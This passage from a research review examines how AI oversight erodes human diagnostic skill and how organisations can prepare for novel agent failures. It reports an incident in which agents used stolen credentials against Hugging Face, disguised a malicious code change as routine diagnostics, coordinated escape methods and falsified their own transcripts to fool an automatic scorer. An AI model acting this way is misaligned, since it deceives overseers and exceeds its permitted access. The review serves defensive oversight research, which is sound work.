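| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who had the AI do their debugging, the part of the work most like diagnosis, scored lowest and were the slowest. People who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI, and took little longer than those who had the AI write everything.

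These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked good questions may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The overall difference is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. But the quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last or close after a week of real work. The assistant was also a chat window running GPT-4o, which current agents far surpass. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning, since users don't have to spend time working out what to ask.

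Other, weaker evidence points the same way. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Part of that gap may have existed already, because people who struggle are more likely to ask for help. The researchers therefore also modelled each person's initial ability, and found that performance with AI systematically overstated how well people later did alone.

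Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for similar differences among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while one learns from it and the other lets it replace practice, and that only a test without AI would tell them apart. However, Yao could not observe who used AI and inferred it from signs such as more solutions passing on the first attempt.

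Programmers report both gaining and losing skills when they work with AI. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that 64.2% of survey respondents reported significant learning benefits from AI, and the same percentage named skill degradation as a challenge. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) read documentation less often when they used AI, and learned fewer programming languages or learned them more superficially. Some were instead getting better at designing software and directing agents.

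Junior developers may also be learning less from their colleagues. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, nearly all interviewees said that juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which software library to use, because AI answered those questions. Juniors still asked about business rules and overall design. Most interviewees thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. These are opinions, and people can misjudge their own skills, as Gillen's pilots did. But the loss of these questions matters for oversight, because a senior engineer who explains why a library fails also teaches the junior how to investigate.

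### Does this apply to new AI failures?

Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers on how people work with automation. They observe that this research typically deals with the physical control of machines, often in emergencies, and that its findings can't simply be applied to office work. Overseers of AI also have little skill to lose compared with pilots and doctors, because few people have ever been good at diagnosing new AI failures. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors, for example, did little better than chance at finding sabotage.

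The underlying skills can decay, however. Someone investigating an agent has to read code, trace network connections and recognise when a log entry makes no sense. Like the former manual operators Bainbridge described, today's experienced responders mostly learned to do this by building and repairing systems before agents could help. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI agents may never develop the foundations they would need to take over. They also cite interviews in which experienced developers had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

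Working with AI agents may also build the skill to step in. Pilots who leave the autopilot on get less practice at flying, but people who work with agents every day get more practice at seeing how agents behave and go wrong, which is what an overseer needs to understand. The experienced Claude Code users who approved fewer steps but interrupted more often may have learned when to pay attention. But this kind of experience mainly teaches people about common mistakes, and Casner's pilots gained nothing measurable from practice with puzzling readings. The experience also goes out of date when a new model behaves differently.

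Of the four problems, the out-of-the-loop problem probably carries over most directly, and it may be the easiest to fix. An overseer who receives an alert about a run that began hours earlier knows almost nothing about what the agents have been doing. If it is safe to pause the agents, the overseer can read the transcripts and catch up. But pausing won't help an overseer who never learned to debug, because they won't understand what the transcripts show.

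None of these studies tested incident responders. A direct test would give the same unfamiliar incident to responders who rely heavily on AI agents and to others who seldom use them, and have both groups investigate it without AI. The ban on AI could be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway.

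## Do monitoring tools preserve or erode the overseer's own ability?

Overseers increasingly use AI to check work as well as do it, relying on AI monitors and on tools that summarise alerts or propose causes. These tools can help people catch far more errors, but may leave them less able to catch errors when a tool fails. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built a mathematical model of this trade-off.

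### Why a better checker makes human skill worth less

Gan and Gan study what they call verification capacity, people's ability to detect a specified error when their usual automated checker is missing or wrong. They measure it using signal detection theory. A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error, so the share of errors caught (the hit rate) means little without the share of sound work rejected (the false-alarm rate). The theory combines the two in one number:

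d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell errors from sound work.

The model assumes that separate sources of evidence add up once d′ is squared:

d′² = what untrained people notice + human skill + what the checker adds

Under the model's usual conditions, each extra unit of evidence helps less than the one before. For example, suppose that untrained people contribute 0.25, reviewers reject 5% of sound work, and training raises their skill from 2 units to 3. The formula then gives:

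| Checker (contribution to d′²) | Errors caught at skill 2 | Errors caught at skill 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 44% | 56% |
| Weak (2.25) | 68% | 76% |
| Excellent (16) | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Without a checker, the training catches twelve more errors in every hundred. With an excellent checker, it catches about one more in every thousand.

Gan and Gan then work out how much practice and training an organisation would choose to pay for. In their illustration, the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, skill fades unless people renew it, and the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. They compare three checkers, each of which works for a long time and then fails.

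| Checker | Practice kept | Skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation drops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much better than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. Retraining starts immediately, so most of the gap closes within ten periods, but the errors missed in the meantime have already got through.

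The organisation has good reason to use the best checker. Averaged over working and interrupted periods, it misses 8.8% of errors with that checker and 15.0% with the worst. The danger is concentrated at the start of an interruption, which is when a deliberate attacker would strike. Requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of errors unaided would add about 15% to the organisation's costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

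A company that bears only part of the harm will keep less skill. With the intermediate checker, a company that bore 30% of the harm would catch 23% of errors when the checker first failed, compared with 50% for one that bore all of it.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from any workplace. Some tools can instead make expertise more valuable, because they produce evidence that only an expert can interpret.

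### Coping without the checker

Reviewers can catch more errors without learning anything if they accept more false alarms. When the best checker fails, its reviewers catch 21.5% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of sound work, so

d′ = z(21.5%) − z(5%) = −0.789 + 1.645 = 0.856

Suppose they now flag anything mildly suspicious and wrongly reject 20% of sound work. Their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed, so d′ is still 0.856. Since z(20%) is −0.842,

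z(hit rate) = 0.856 − 0.842 = 0.014

which corresponds to a hit rate of 50.6%. The cost is that they hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound pieces of work instead of 50, and they still miss half of the errors. Pausing the whole service takes this approach to its limit.

The organisation can also keep more skill than it needs day to day. Suppose that it needs a skill level of 1 throughout an interruption, that skill falls by 10% each period, and that training started when the checker fails takes four periods to help. Staff then have to cover four rounds of decisions with the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, they fall to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729. To still have 1 in the fourth round, they need to start with

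1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

or about 37% more than the requirement. They need less if trained people are already due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps them in practice.

Both calculations assume that the organisation knows which error it is looking for and that the checker has failed. The model also assumes that errors don't become more common when the checker is down, and that nobody times them to exploit the gap. Gan and Gan state that their framework does not establish protection against unknown failures.

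The first two assumptions do not hold for a novel failure. Nobody can measure a reviewer's d′ for an error that has not been described, and planting known errors tests only for errors of those kinds. The checker may also keep running normally while it misses the new failure. Reviewers then get no signal to accept more false alarms or start retraining, so they may unknowingly be in the same position as the staff who caught 21.5%.

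The model is still relevant to novel failures, because diagnosing one requires ordinary skills such as reading code and questioning a strange log entry. If good monitoring tools remove the routine work that maintains those skills, they probably weaken diagnosis too. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

### How AI analysts read the Hugging Face transcripts

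The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what people gain and lose when AI does most of the reading. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to their report, they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board.

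Three people could not read all that in six days, so they gave most of it to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credit. Safety filters hindered the investigators at first, as they had hindered Hugging Face's own staff, but OpenAI gave the investigators a version of the model without those filters.

The AI analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to deceive people and attempts to edit messages. They also helped estimate when each action happened, since the transcripts recorded only approximate start and end times. The investigators tested this method by hiding known times and estimating them from the surrounding ones. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, but a few were off by hours.

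Using AI, the investigators could trace messages between agents and reconstruct projects involving hundreds of agents. They considered a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time available.

One of their most useful checks was to take random messages from the board and look for the agents that had written them. On the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, they could initially trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to agents in their collection. They told OpenAI that important events might be missing, and OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set of transcripts. When they repeated the check with 100 messages, they could trace 99.

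AI did much of the searching in that check, but the check worked because people had asked what the collection might be missing and had a second record to compare it with. Even an accurate AI summary of the first 285 transcripts could not have shown what was in the others.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis from some of the twelve searches.

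The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as routine diagnostics. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review it, that analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the message board.

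The second opinion helped little because both analysts ran on the same model and read the same one-sided account. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model too. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but they doubted they would have noticed if one had lied.

They also had trouble checking the analysts' work. A message on the board made little sense without its context, and finding the context meant reading more transcripts or trusting another summary. They concluded that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. As a result, they were less confident in their account than they would be in an account of an incident small enough to investigate by hand.

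The investigators also made mistakes. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated much of the work. A person who reads only selected extracts can hold a mistaken interpretation for a long time, because the extracts may leave out the evidence against it.

Six days is too short for the investigators' skills to have decayed, and nobody tested those skills. But like Bainbridge's operators, the investigators could often judge only whether the machine's results seemed acceptable.

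### When the transcript itself is false

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Agents had worked out how to take over part of the system that carried out their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

The investigators found at least 96 transcripts like this. All the cases were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts showed the steps the agents took to set up the trick. In the cases they saw, the tricks were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. So the falsification does not seem to have changed the main account of the attack.

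An overseer who reads a transcript perfectly will still reach the wrong conclusion if the commands in it never ran. An AI search for deception missed the falsified commands, which the investigators found by following up on other results from that search. They then ran a new search specifically for tampering. That search also missed a falsified entry, by the agent that had started the message board, and the investigators could not rule out having missed more skilful falsification.

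An AI monitor that reads only transcripts has the same weakness, and adding a second monitor that reads the same transcripts will not remove it. Overseers need to compare the transcript with a record that the agent can't alter, such as network logs kept on a separate computer. They also need enough technical skill to recognise when the two disagree.

### Displays for events nobody anticipated

Some tools aim to help people reason rather than do it for them. Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente proposed one approach, ecological interface design, in the early 1990s. Ordinary control-room screens mostly show pipes, pumps and valves beside readings that designers choose for the events they expect. Designers of an ecological interface start from the system's purpose and the physical laws it obeys, and show those relationships directly.

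An ecological display might compare the mass and energy entering part of a plant with the mass and energy leaving it. If more water goes in than comes out and the level isn't rising, the operator knows water is escaping, even if nobody imagined that leak. A display like this might have helped the crew at Three Mile Island, who thought they had too much water when they were losing it.

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested the idea at Halden with six licensed crews from a working nuclear plant. After seven hours of training, each crew went through six scenarios in a full-scale simulator. Procedures covered the faults in only three of the scenarios. The crews used computer versions of the plant's original panels, an improved version with extra graphics, or ecological displays.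 Only the turbine operator had the ecological displays, so the researchers compared only turbine operators' performance.

An expert awarded points for how closely each operator followed a solution prepared in advance. The researchers scored the five to ten minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it, and adjusted the scores for how demanding the operators found the work.

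The ecological displays gave a clear advantage before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. The differences were otherwise negligible. In the same trial, operators understood the plant's state better with the ecological displays than with the original panels when no procedure applied, but not when one did.

This evidence is unusually relevant because the operators were professionals and their procedures did not cover the faults. But the theory predicted that the displays would also help operators deal with the fault after the alarm, and they did not. Helping someone notice a new problem early may therefore be easier than helping them solve it. The study was also small, some of the researchers had helped design the displays, and the experts who prepared the ideal solutions already knew what the faults were.

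A designer could try something similar for AI agents. In a test that requires agents to work separately, a display could draw a line whenever one agent read something another had written. Any line would show that the test was no longer valid, whatever method the agents had used, so an overseer could understand the display without first guessing how they would break the rules. The Halden results can't show whether this would work, because a power plant obeys known physical laws, while many rules for agents are only what their developers intended.

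### Thinking before seeing the answer

A less ambitious approach is to change when people see a tool's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think about a decision as they make it, can reduce overreliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues describe several. A tool can ask people to record their own answer before it shows its recommendation, or let them choose whether to see the recommendation at all. At a risky moment, it can ask what evidence would change their mind.

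If a responder sees "compromised server" at the top of an AI summary, they may fixate on that explanation and let it shape which logs they open. Writing down their own explanation first directly addresses this problem, and any disagreement with the tool then gives them a reason to investigate. The tool's answer also gives them feedback on their own diagnosis, although that feedback is only as good as the tool.

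However, people may not like these features. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance. If each of a hundred routine alerts required an extra step, overseers could also start clicking through it without thinking. Reducing overreliance today doesn't necessarily preserve skill over the next year, and measuring that would require a later test without the tool.

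Mitchell and colleagues go further than Gan and Gan, arguing that current AI agents wear down the attention and judgement that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, and training then produces more such plans. Later users would then find it even harder to look closely.

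Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and a wrong one can anchor their thinking. They reject the view that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because that view depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

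The claim that oversight itself does the damage is stronger than the evidence for it. Much of the research Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who used AI to write, code or make decisions, not people whose job was to supervise it. Some of it is self-reported. The feedback loop is plausible, since user ratings seem to have helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but they present it as a potential problem and do not measure it. Their more modest claim, that developers rarely design agents around what overseers need, has better support.

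They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did when it slipped dangerous commands into permission prompts. This could reveal fading attention before it causes an accident. But it tests reviewers only on errors that someone has thought of, and employers could use the records to rate staff.

### Should AI respond first when software fails?

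Software companies have begun to use AI for on-call work, which was once a main source of practice at diagnosing faults. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should be the first responders to software incidents. They would sort alerts, investigate causes, fix what they could, and page an engineer only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled.

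Tane argues that companies set alarm thresholds high to limit how often they wake engineers, so they ignore small changes that might be early signs of trouble. An agent could examine all of those changes and test several explanations at once. This might help with novel failures in particular. For instance, the first probes of Hugging Face's systems each fell below the escalation threshold, and an agent that examined them together might have spotted the attack sooner.

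There is some evidence that agents can handle ordinary incidents. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude became the first responder for failures in the systems that test and release the company's code. Claude posted its first analysis within 14 minutes in half of incidents, and named the cause within four minutes in the fastest cases. When 44 tests on a new service stopped running, Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. An engineer then asked a colleague to switch it back.

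Anthropic was describing its own product, and it did not report how often Claude's first analysis was wrong or measure how the arrangement affects engineers' skills. Its account suggests both harm and benefit to those skills. Sachin Malhotra, the engineer who built the system, created a 617-line investigation guide by working through an incident with Claude step by step. He already knew how to investigate, but an engineer who joins now may get far fewer chances to learn. However, engineers can also learn from Claude's log of lessons from past incidents, which includes a correction to Malhotra for theorising from a settings file before he had checked the data.

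Hochstein, replying to Tane, expects some teams to adopt the idea and agents to fix many incidents, but he is concerned about the exceptions. He cites Ashby's law, a principle about control systems, which holds that a controller must be more complex to handle more situations. Agents may be complex enough to deal with many kinds of fault, but that complexity makes their behaviour hard for people to predict. They also need permission to change live systems before they can fix anything. Hochstein worries that an agent that can't solve a problem will keep trying instead of paging someone, and that engineers will have to fight the agent while they diagnose the original problem.

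Tane's plan depends on the agent recognising that a failure is new, which people often can't do. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders treated agents that were sharing escape methods as an ordinary compromised server. An agent could make the same mistake, apply a familiar fix and close the case without any engineer hearing about it. Written rules don't solve this. Anthropic gives an example rule that pages an engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for over five minutes outside a planned release. Under that rule, a new kind of failure that affects 1% of requests would only be logged.

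Tane suggests a trial that any team could run. An agent investigates the team's noisiest alert for two weeks and posts its findings before any engineer looks. The team then counts how often an engineer concluded something that the agent had not. But a noisy alert mostly produces familiar false alarms, and two weeks will probably not include a novel failure. The engineers would also see the agent's answer first, which makes them more likely to agree with it. The trial would be more informative if they recorded their own conclusions before reading the agent's.

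Letting agents investigate but not change anything would prevent much of the damage Hochstein describes, and Anthropic's starter kit for other companies works this way. But it would not preserve engineers' skill, because the agent would do the diagnosis, which they most need to practise. Engineers would still carry out the repair, but that is often as simple as switching a setting back.

### Which features preserve skill?

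The best test of whether a tool preserves skill is to take it away and see how people do. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* came close to this with students learning to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft. Some trained with an ecological interface and others with instruction. The two groups performed about equally well in the final sessions, but the students who had used the interface reasoned more laboriously and considered goals beyond the immediate conflict, even after the researchers removed it. The interface seems to have changed how they thought about the problem without making them measurably better at solving it.

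Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, which also tested people without the AI assistant, is reasonable evidence that people learn less when AI does their work for them. It is weaker evidence about which kinds of help avoid this, because the participants chose how to use the assistant.

On present evidence, the most promising tools show people how a system's parts relate, ask for their judgement before giving advice, and provide explanations as well as answers. Tools should also make the original records easy to reach, though the evidence for this comes mainly from the Hugging Face investigation, where summaries alone would have misled the investigators. A tool that presents a finished diagnosis for approval seems to pose the greatest risk to overseers' skill, even if it is the most useful on an ordinary day.

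None of these studies followed overseers of AI agents for months and then gave them a novel failure to diagnose. Gan and Gan propose part of such a study. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order and regularly test every team without it. A test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish the best-prepared reviewers in their illustration from the worst-prepared, but not to detect one period's loss of skill. To learn about novel failures, the researchers would also have to include faults of a kind new to both the reviewers and the tool, and ask the reviewers to explain what had gone wrong as well as flag it.

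## What can an organisation prepare for a failure it cannot foresee?

An organisation can decide in advance what it must protect in any emergency, who may stop the work, and how its staff will practise, even though no one can write instructions for a failure that no one has imagined.

### Responses that need no diagnosis

Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that, before the accident at Three Mile Island, reactor crews had to identify the type of accident before they could choose a procedure. Even the right procedure was little help, he writes, if the equipment it called for was broken.

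After the accident, the NRC made plants rewrite their emergency procedures. It told each plant in December 1982 to submit a package for the upgrade and began auditing the results in 1984, according to its *Task HF4*. In draft guidance, the NRC (2002) asks plants that don't use the industry's generic guidelines to put the steps in an order that operators can follow "without first having diagnosed the specific event".

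These symptom-based procedures start from a few functions that matter in every accident, such as stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and keeping radioactive material inside the building. The crew checks each function on the instruments and, if one is failing, tries the available ways of restoring it. Lochbaum explains that crews repeat the checks, so they respond to the plant's present state and can use a pump that was broken an hour ago but works now. Separate instructions explain how to start the pump.

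At Three Mile Island, a procedure like this would have had the crew check whether the core was being cooled. They would then probably have kept the emergency water running, even if they never found the open valve.

This approach has limits, because workers following a procedure to restore cooling by any available means may find that they have none. Workers at Fukushima Daiichi had guidelines of this type in 2011 and still could not prevent severe damage to three reactor cores.

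### An AI counterpart

An AI company could build a similar procedure around conditions that should hold whatever its agents are doing. A rough version might look like this:

| What should be true | How to check | What to do if it is false, or nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach only the systems their task allows | Read network logs that agents can't alter | Block the run's outside connections |
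| Agents hold only the passwords and keys people gave them | List every active account and key | Revoke them all and issue new ones |
| Agents meant to work alone have no contact | Look for files that one run wrote and another read | Pause every run that uses the shared service |
| People can stop the agents | Stop one and confirm that its programs have ended | Cut off its machines from outside |
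| The records are complete | Compare transcripts with separate logs | Copy everything to storage that agents can't reach |

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders already knew that agents meant to work alone were in contact with each other. Under the third row, they would have had to pause the runs, whether or not the port sweep was a normal part of a hacking test.

Such a list, if written now, should cover the July incident, because its writer knows which conditions failed then. Its value for the next incident depends on how general the conditions are. The third row covers messages hidden in folder names as well as plain notes, but it doesn't cover agents that behave alike without exchanging anything, as they might if they all learned the same bad habit in training.

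OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff can also apply without a diagnosis. Its monitors now read chains of thought during training and testing of its leading models, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It also aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of a detection.

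The first alert on 19 July came at 12:03. Under those limits, staff would have had half an hour to be notified and half an hour to decide, so the pause would have come by 13:03. That was before the agents read the stored secrets and about four and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs. However, the alert came from an ordinary security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule only for its chain-of-thought monitors.

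The rule also has a loophole, because it still depends on diagnosis. Staff can avoid a pause by deciding that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders traced a port sweep to a test of hacking ability, and they could have called the alert a false alarm in good faith well within half an hour.

As a partial remedy, OpenAI plans to list behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs. Under that list, the message board alone would have required a response on 27 June.

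### What stopping costs

Most alerts are false, so a strict rule will stop a lot of harmless work. Let p be the chance that an alert is true, C the cost of a pause, and H the average harm from a true alert that people ignore. If a pause prevents all of that harm, it is worth its cost when

p × H > C, or H > C / p

In the earlier example, one alert in 112 was true, so H would have to be more than 112 times C for pausing to make sense. If each pause wastes $2,000 of computing time, the failure behind a true alert would have to do more than about $224,000 of damage if not paused. A break-in at another company could easily do that much damage, but a spoiled test score probably wouldn't. Pausing for all 10,089 alerts in that example would cost about $20 million, which is a good reason to reserve automatic pauses for the severe ones.

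Nobody knows p or H for a new kind of failure, but a company can reduce C. If engineers can freeze a run and later continue from the same point, a false stop causes little more than a delay. Blocking the internet connection while the agent keeps working may disrupt the work even less. If an agent is halfway through changing a live database, engineers need to have designed a safe stopping point in advance.

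Stopping can also destroy evidence. Anything a program holds only in memory is lost when it ends, and rebuilding a server can erase what the intruder left there. Responders should copy this data first when they have time. On 5 July, OpenAI took Artifactory offline and preserved its storage before rebuilding it. If agents are still spreading to other machines, responders have to cut their access first, even if some records are lost. The copies also need to be stored where agents can't read them, since the agents of 19 July regained control with a key that earlier agents had left in an open part of Artifactory.

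The pressure to resume begins as soon as the work stops, because staff are waiting, computers sit idle, and people can see the delay but not the harm that the pause prevented. After the July repair, OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations before the people in charge understood the message board, and agents were soon back on the internet.

A company can plan for that pressure by setting conditions for restarting as well as for stopping. Responders might have to explain every odd cue they found, or restart a small number of runs and watch for the same symptoms, however they arise. The failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July could not show whether agents would find another way out.

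OpenAI was more cautious later in the month. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack, and it did not automatically allow even its lower-risk hacking tests to resume. It now promises to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Responders who are paged can already end an experiment, and OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

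Formal authority to stop work may not be enough if stopping harmless work damages someone's career. An on-call engineer who stops nine harmless runs to catch one bad one will look wrong nine times. Managers have to accept those nine stops as an expected result of the rule, or staff will soon find reasons not to use it.

### Keeping a plan usable

Emergency plans go out of date, particularly if people rarely use them. After Fukushima, the NRC surveyed American plants' guidelines for accidents in which the core is already damaged. Every plant had them, and 92% had trained workers on them. But Lochbaum reports that only 77% retrained workers periodically, 75% updated the guidelines when they modified the plant, and 60% had used them in an emergency exercise.

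Under the guidelines at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, operators were supposed to prevent a hydrogen explosion by switching on devices that recombine the gas with oxygen, but the owner had stopped maintaining those devices and planned to remove them.

AI companies rebuild their systems far more often than nuclear plants do, so their plans probably go out of date faster. A shutdown tool may not cover a type of run that someone added last month. In July, OpenAI shut down the models behind the attack but missed one version. Regularly stopping a harmless run as a test would reveal some of these gaps.

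A plan can also make improvisation easier. Rannene, Olivier-Maget and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Plans Meet Reality* that crisis planning and improvisation support each other, and cite research suggesting that people improvise better when they already know the tasks and goals. They propose research on chemical plants but don't test a plan, and they say that how improvisation gets into real crisis plans "remains poorly understood". One modest step would be to write the purpose beside each instruction, since Rasmussen observed that rules usually leave it out.

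### Training for surprise

Drills can give a false impression of readiness. In a study published in 2013, Casner, Geven and the airline pilot Kent Williams gave eighteen Boeing 747 pilots simulated emergencies in the form they knew from training. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) reports that all eighteen responded correctly. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical mistakes. Casner described ordinary drills as exercises "in which people know exactly what's coming and when".

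The emergencies were not new, so the pilots had learned the responses but not how to recognise when to use them. PsyPost describes a similar effect in an eye-tracking study. No pilots crashed after an engine failure they expected, but only 54.5% landed safely after an unexpected one. Those who landed safely tended to look longer at the instruments for speed, height and the aircraft's attitude.

More drills of the same type won't solve this. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US aviation regulator, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that modern aircraft have too many possible states for if-then checklists to cover. They expect the remaining emergencies to become rarer and less alike as automation improves.

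Dutch researchers tested a different kind of practice on 20 airline pilots, using a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Each pilot practised for about half an hour in total, making 14 short flights with a failed engine or rudder. Ten pilots learned in advance what would fail and then repeated much the same flight several times. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing, the side it affected and the wind kept changing. Their flights came in pairs, and they got the explanation after the first flight of each pair.

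All the pilots then faced a combination of failures they had not practised. The right engine gradually lost most of its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the controls could not overcome the uneven thrust from one strong engine, so if a pilot slowed down for a normal landing and then added power, the aircraft would start to roll. The pilots' earlier practice had covered the principle but not how to land.

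| Result | Varied practice (10 pilots) | Predictable practice (10 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Came down elsewhere | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average throttle when speed fell to 80 knots (lower was safer) | 19% | 56% |
| Average rating of their own understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |

The throttle gap is large, about 1.3 standard deviations. During training, the pilots with varied practice had been slower to identify some of the failures, so an instructor who judged by speed might have preferred the other method.

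The benefit did not clearly extend to a different kind of surprise. In another test, the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault unrelated to uneven thrust. Pilots with varied practice identified it in an average of 118 seconds, compared with 136 seconds for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots a principle they could use in a new situation, but there is little sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

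The groups were small, and the researchers moved three pilots between them to balance the groups' experience. The tests also came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted.

A general routine for surprises can help too, but it has drawbacks. In another experiment, researchers taught pilots a short memorised procedure to use when startled. Those pilots made better decisions in the test scenarios, but their immediate responses were worse, and some used the routine at the wrong moment. An overseer who can freeze an agent first would lose less by stopping to think.

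### What a drill for AI overseers might involve

The Dutch result suggests choosing a few principles that explain many failures and varying everything else. One principle might be that agents will use any shared service to pass information. Instructors could build one exercise around a storage server, another around a web cache and a third around a calendar, without telling responders which was involved. Some exercises should contain no failure, since responders also have to recognise harmless oddities.

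Aviation researchers have also combined faults so that no single checklist covers them. In the first of Woltjer and colleagues' two experiments, a change in the wind forced each of twelve 747 crews to abandon a landing. The autopilot then subtly stopped following the heading they had set, and birds damaged three of the four engines. The crews could either return at once or stabilise the aircraft and investigate. People responding to an AI failure could face a similar choice, with a misleading log entry in place of the autopilot fault.

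Blind audits of models with planted flaws could supply some of the cases, as long as the organisers kept changing the flaws.

A company could test whether such drills work by repeating the Dutch experiment. It would randomly assign responders to equal hours of predictable or varied exercises, then page them months later with two staged incidents, one related to the exercises and one unrelated. It would measure how long they took to contain each incident, whether they identified the cause, and how often they stopped harmless work. If varied practice helped only with the related incident, the company would know that it had taught one principle and would need to keep adding others.

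### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require operators to practise. Gan and Gan summarise the American rules for reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job. Each year, every licensed operator also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

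Airline pilots in the United States must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. That rule prevents long gaps, but it doesn't measure how well a pilot can fly without automation or diagnose a fault.

In 2013, the American aviation regulator also urged airlines to include manual flying in both training and normal operations, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce the skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at flying manually. It also couldn't easily find out how often they did so.

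A shift requirement would be easy to copy for AI overseers but might achieve very little. An overseer could spend 56 hours a quarter approving permission prompts and never investigate anything. Gan and Gan similarly argue that counting course hours or clicks doesn't show that people have learned. A better rule would count the investigations each overseer carried out without an AI summary and require a yearly test on an unfamiliar case.

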